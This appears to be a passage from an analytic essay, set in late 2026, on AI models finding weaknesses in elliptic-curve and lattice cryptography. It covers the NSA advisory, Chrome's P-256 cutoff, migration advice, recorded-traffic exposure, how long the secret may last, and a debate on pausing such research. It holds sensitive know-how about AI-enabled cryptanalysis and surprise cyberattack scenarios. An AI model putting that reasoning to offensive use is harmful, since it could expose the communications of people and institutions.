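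The last such change, from RSA to elliptic curves, was never finished. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin recalls in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the NSA urged people to switch in 2005. Ten years later, it told those who hadn't to save their money and wait for post-quantum methods, which NIST took another nine years to standardize. Governments' deadlines for adopting these methods run to 2035, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

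Some parts of the internet can change much faster. Britain's NCSC estimates that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of the country's internet traffic, mostly because large companies updated their software without users having to do anything. Browsers can also change which website certificates they trust. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular website. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced on December 3 that from March 15, 2027, Chrome would stop trusting certificates whose issuers sign with P-256, a common elliptic curve.

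That gives the web 102 days. Hurst (2026) counted current certificates in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* and found that about one in four depends on such an issuer. Nearly all of these will expire before the deadline anyway, so most websites will get a replacement at their next renewal. But the replacements will use RSA or a larger elliptic curve, which a quantum computer could also break. The rule also doesn't cover the private certificates that organizations issue for their own systems.

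### The lattice results of November 30

In the summer, Anthropic had already used Claude Mythos Preview to attack encryption. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and a better attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used method for encrypting data once two computers share a key. Neither attack affected any system in use.

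The November results came from an internal Claude model. Anthropic shared them with several outside cryptographers on November 16, two weeks before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the group's verdict. The main result is an attack on the kind of lattice that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. It needs a quantum computer and is far slower than previously known attacks, which are themselves far from practical. Even 2^1000 operations would not come close to breaking the smallest versions of the two standards.

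The result matters because of how the cost grows. If *n* is the size of the lattice's building blocks, the attack's running time is roughly

*steps = n^(c × log n)*

where *c* is a constant for a given number of blocks. This grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. Both standards use *n* = 256, whose base-2 logarithm is 8, so the formula gives 2^(64*c*) steps. A cost above 2^1000 means that *c* is at least 16. If somebody reduced it to 2, the attack would take about 2^128 steps, which is close to the level of security the smallest versions aim for. Nobody knows whether that is possible, and the formula leaves out other factors. CIRG expects the attack to improve but still recommends switching to the new standards, since a quantum computer could break the old methods with far less work.

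Anthropic also reported finding no better way to attack any mainstream lattice method with ordinary computers. That is useful to defenders because it means a very capable model failed to break the new standards.

### The weaknesses in cryptography now in use

On December 2, the NSA warned that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods. In a joint statement with CISA and a White House office, it said the advances were not an "immediate and widespread threat".

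Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said the next day that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned different algorithms from those in the lattice papers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Many people had assumed it was about those papers. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery, and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts. The prime minister's office considered the risk serious but neither imminent nor pervasive, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

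*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that each had found cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to those standards over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

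| When | Who knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| In the months before December | Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI | Told the US government promptly |
| By December 2 | The US government | Urged a faster switch |
| By December 3 | The NCSC, through classified channels | Confirmed the discovery but named no algorithms |
| By December 3 | Cloudflare's chief executive, after a briefing | Told people to treat the switch as urgent |
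| December 5 | The public, from the developers | Learned that two companies had found weaknesses |

The warnings conflict less than they seem to. A switch can be urgent even if nobody is attacking yet, because it takes so long.

### What outsiders have worked out

In its instructions, the NSA asks operators to list every system that uses certain cryptographic methods. These include nearly all the 256-bit elliptic curves in common use, but not RSA or the larger curve P-384. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the NSA mentioned no breakthrough in building quantum computers. Bellovin concludes on SMBlog that AI has probably made no progress on factoring, since the NSA still accepts RSA.

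None of this is confirmed. The cryptographer Adam Back pointed out that the NSA's approved list has excluded P-256 since 2015, so its absence now may not be significant. According to Martin (2026), in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*, Google may have followed that list in choosing which certificates to reject. Schneier had heard from a source he trusts that P-256 was broken, but he didn't know the details. Cryptographers call a method broken as soon as it is weaker than its designers intended.

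A weakness of this kind could be serious but hard to exploit. The best published attack takes about 2^128 steps on a 256-bit curve and about 2^192 on P-384. If a new method halved both exponents, attacking a 256-bit curve would take 2^64 steps, which a rich state could carry out against a valuable target, while attacking P-384 would take 2^96, which nobody could manage. This example is hypothetical, but it would fit both the NSA's choice of stopgaps and Whitehouse's view that the threat concerns national security.

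### What defenders can do without knowing the flaw

Defenders usually have to find a software flaw before they can repair it, but they can deal with a weakness in an encryption method by switching to another method. Replacements already exist because governments and companies were preparing for quantum computers. In July, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green's argument that AI could hardly have become good at breaking encryption at a better time, since the world was already changing its methods.

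Valsorda recommends starting with key exchange. Most up-to-date browsers and servers can already use a hybrid, which combines ML-KEM with an elliptic curve so that an attacker has to break both. The NSA used to oppose hybrids but now accepts them, which Valsorda takes as a sign that the agency is in a hurry. Signatures will take longer, and organizations that can't yet use ML-DSA for them can move to RSA with 3,072-bit keys or to P-384 in the meantime.

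Post-quantum methods carry some risk of their own. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the NSA's advice because they are relatively new. If Valsorda is right about the elliptic curves, the most common hybrid now depends mostly on ML-KEM, because its other half is a 256-bit curve. That is one reason NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) recommends designing systems so that their owners can replace a method quickly. An organization that has to rebuild its equipment to adopt ML-KEM should make sure that replacing ML-KEM later won't require another rebuild.

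Unlike Project Glasswing, this response doesn't require access to a model, so a small clinic can start as soon as a large bank, though the clinic will probably wait for its suppliers. An ordinary website gets its new certificate from its hosting provider, but a scanner that its manufacturer no longer updates may never support the new methods.

Only the owner of a bitcoin can move it to a safer address, so coins whose owners have lost their keys can't move at all. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collected reports that four wallets untouched since Bitcoin's first year moved their coins within hours of the NSA's warning.

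### Traffic recorded today

An attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a method becomes available. The NSA warns that adversaries are already recording traffic for this purpose. Switching to a new encryption method protects only messages sent afterward. Software flaws don't pose the same problem, because once a server is patched, an attacker cannot go back and break into the unpatched version.

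For recorded messages, the usual subtraction of dates therefore needs another term:

*period of exposed traffic = date of the switch − date of the attack + time the messages must stay secret*

Suppose a clinic replaces its old encryption method on January 1, 2028, and attackers become able to break that method a year later. By the earlier definition, the clinic has no offensive window. But if its test results must stay private for 20 years, any recorded traffic from January 2009 until the switch, a span of 19 years, is at risk.

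Most people's traffic isn't worth storing for that long. Bellovin notes that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years, but that he won't mind who reads his Amazon purchase history by then. Later decryption would do more harm to diplomats, weapons designers and people with sensitive medical records. Signatures mostly don't have this problem, because forging a login to a website that has since closed achieves nothing.

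### How long the secret can last

As far as anyone has said publicly, two American developers have the capability, and the US government knows about it. The secret is worth keeping only if it lasts until most important systems have switched. The table shows how long the offensive window would be if another developer's model found the weaknesses and an attacker could use them immediately. It assumes each group finishes on its deadline.

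| Systems and deadline | Found June 5, 2027 | Found December 5, 2027 | Found December 5, 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own, June 30, 2027 | 25 days | None | None |
| Britain's highest-priority systems, end of 2030 | 3.6 years | 3.1 years | 2.1 years |
| Those that wait for the last government deadlines, end of 2035 | 8.6 years | 8.1 years | 7.1 years |

These windows are far longer than those in the earlier cases, and most would still be open even after two years of secrecy. The NCSC has not brought its 2030 deadline forward, though Whitehouse stressed that the deadline is not optional. If the attack is expensive, only a few organizations would be at risk at first.

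It is a bad sign for secrecy that two companies found weaknesses separately. The joint statement leaves open whether they found the same ones. If they did, a third developer with a similar model would probably find them too. If they didn't, there are probably more to find. Biologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish are in a lake from the overlap between two catches:

*estimated total = found by A × found by B / found by both*

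If each company found two weaknesses, the estimate would be two if the lists were identical and four if they shared only one. Numbers this small make the estimate barely more than a guess, and two similar models may both have found the easiest flaws.

Open-weight models have recently been about four to seven months behind the best public models at hacking. The models that found these weaknesses are unreleased, so open-weight models should be further behind them. But rivals now know there is something to find, and the NSA's list gives them clues about where to look, much as a patch does. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, expects a Chinese model to find the same result within months to a year. He offers no calculation, but planning on the secret lasting until 2030 would be unwise.

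### A holder who stays silent

Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses they found, but a state or a less scrupulous developer might have secretly used them. The window would then last until somebody else found and reported the same weakness, plus the years needed to switch to other cryptography. Victims would have little chance of noticing. Hugging Face could detect its intruders from security alerts, but decrypting a recorded message elsewhere leaves no trace on the victim's systems to trigger an alert.

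Wang suspects that this has already happened. In 2015 the NSA removed P-256 from its approved list and required a much higher security level for elliptic curves than for RSA. It also discouraged further moves to elliptic curves, citing quantum computers, although quantum computers would break RSA as well. He thinks the NSA knew of a weakness and said nothing until AI was about to reveal it.

No direct evidence supports this suspicion, and Whitehouse's description of the discovery as new counts against it. The NSA could also have preferred larger curves without knowing of an attack. But the suspicion is hard to disprove, since the NSA both protects American communications and spies on those of other countries.

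A state could also save its discoveries for a single large attack. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre and Predd of RAND, a US research institute, imagined an AI so good at finding and exploiting flaws that its owner could launch a "splendid first cyber strike", disabling an enemy's ability to retaliate with cyberattacks. If that were possible, even a short lead could decide a conflict, and the side that held it would have a reason to attack before losing it.

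They also doubted that breakthroughs usually work this way. New technology has rarely had an immediate, decisive effect on the military balance, and how well an institution adopts it tends to matter more than who has it first. An attacker would also have to get into many separate networks in advance without anyone noticing, and could not rehearse the whole attack. Some systems aren't connected to any network, and a country whose computers fail can still retaliate with conventional or nuclear weapons.

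Broken encryption would help such an attacker read plans, steal passwords or forge software updates, but it wouldn't shut down an army by itself. Spying is the more likely use, because an attacker who only listens can keep the advantage for years, while a large attack would reveal it.

### Whether to pause the research

Anthropic and OpenAI could stop looking for new weaknesses until more of the world has switched, but their joint statement did not announce a pause. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reported that the companies were restricting access to the research. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

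The argument for a pause is that knowledge of a new attack is dangerous until people have switched away from the vulnerable algorithm. A leak would be less likely with fewer researchers and fewer stored results, and outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. A pause would also keep researchers from finding problems faster than anyone can respond. If a model broke RSA and P-384 next month, organizations that had just moved to them would have to move again.

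The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in Fortune that slowing legitimate research would be a mistake, though she wants researchers to disclose their results carefully. Such discoveries may not stay inside one country or a few companies, so a pause by the two American developers might only let somebody else find the next weakness first. Anthropic and OpenAI make the same argument, and add that people come to trust encryption when it survives attempts to break it. Both companies have an interest in continuing their research, but the point about trust is a long-standing principle in cryptography.

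The argument against a pause is strongest for the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Much of the world is about to depend on them, and it would be far better to learn of a serious weakness before the switch than after it. CIRG wants developers to report which systems resisted attack and how much effort the attempts took, which developers can't do if they stop testing. Research on the 256-bit curves matters less, because the advice to abandon them would stay the same whatever it found. For RSA and P-384, defenders need to know whether these stopgaps will stay secure until the switch is complete.

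Keeping a method secret for a time is easier to justify than not looking for it, but secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the result. Green's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that anyone could test an attack like the one on HAWK by running its code, while experts might need to examine the proof of a subtler improvement. For the December weaknesses, outsiders have to rely on the word of the companies and the governments they briefed.
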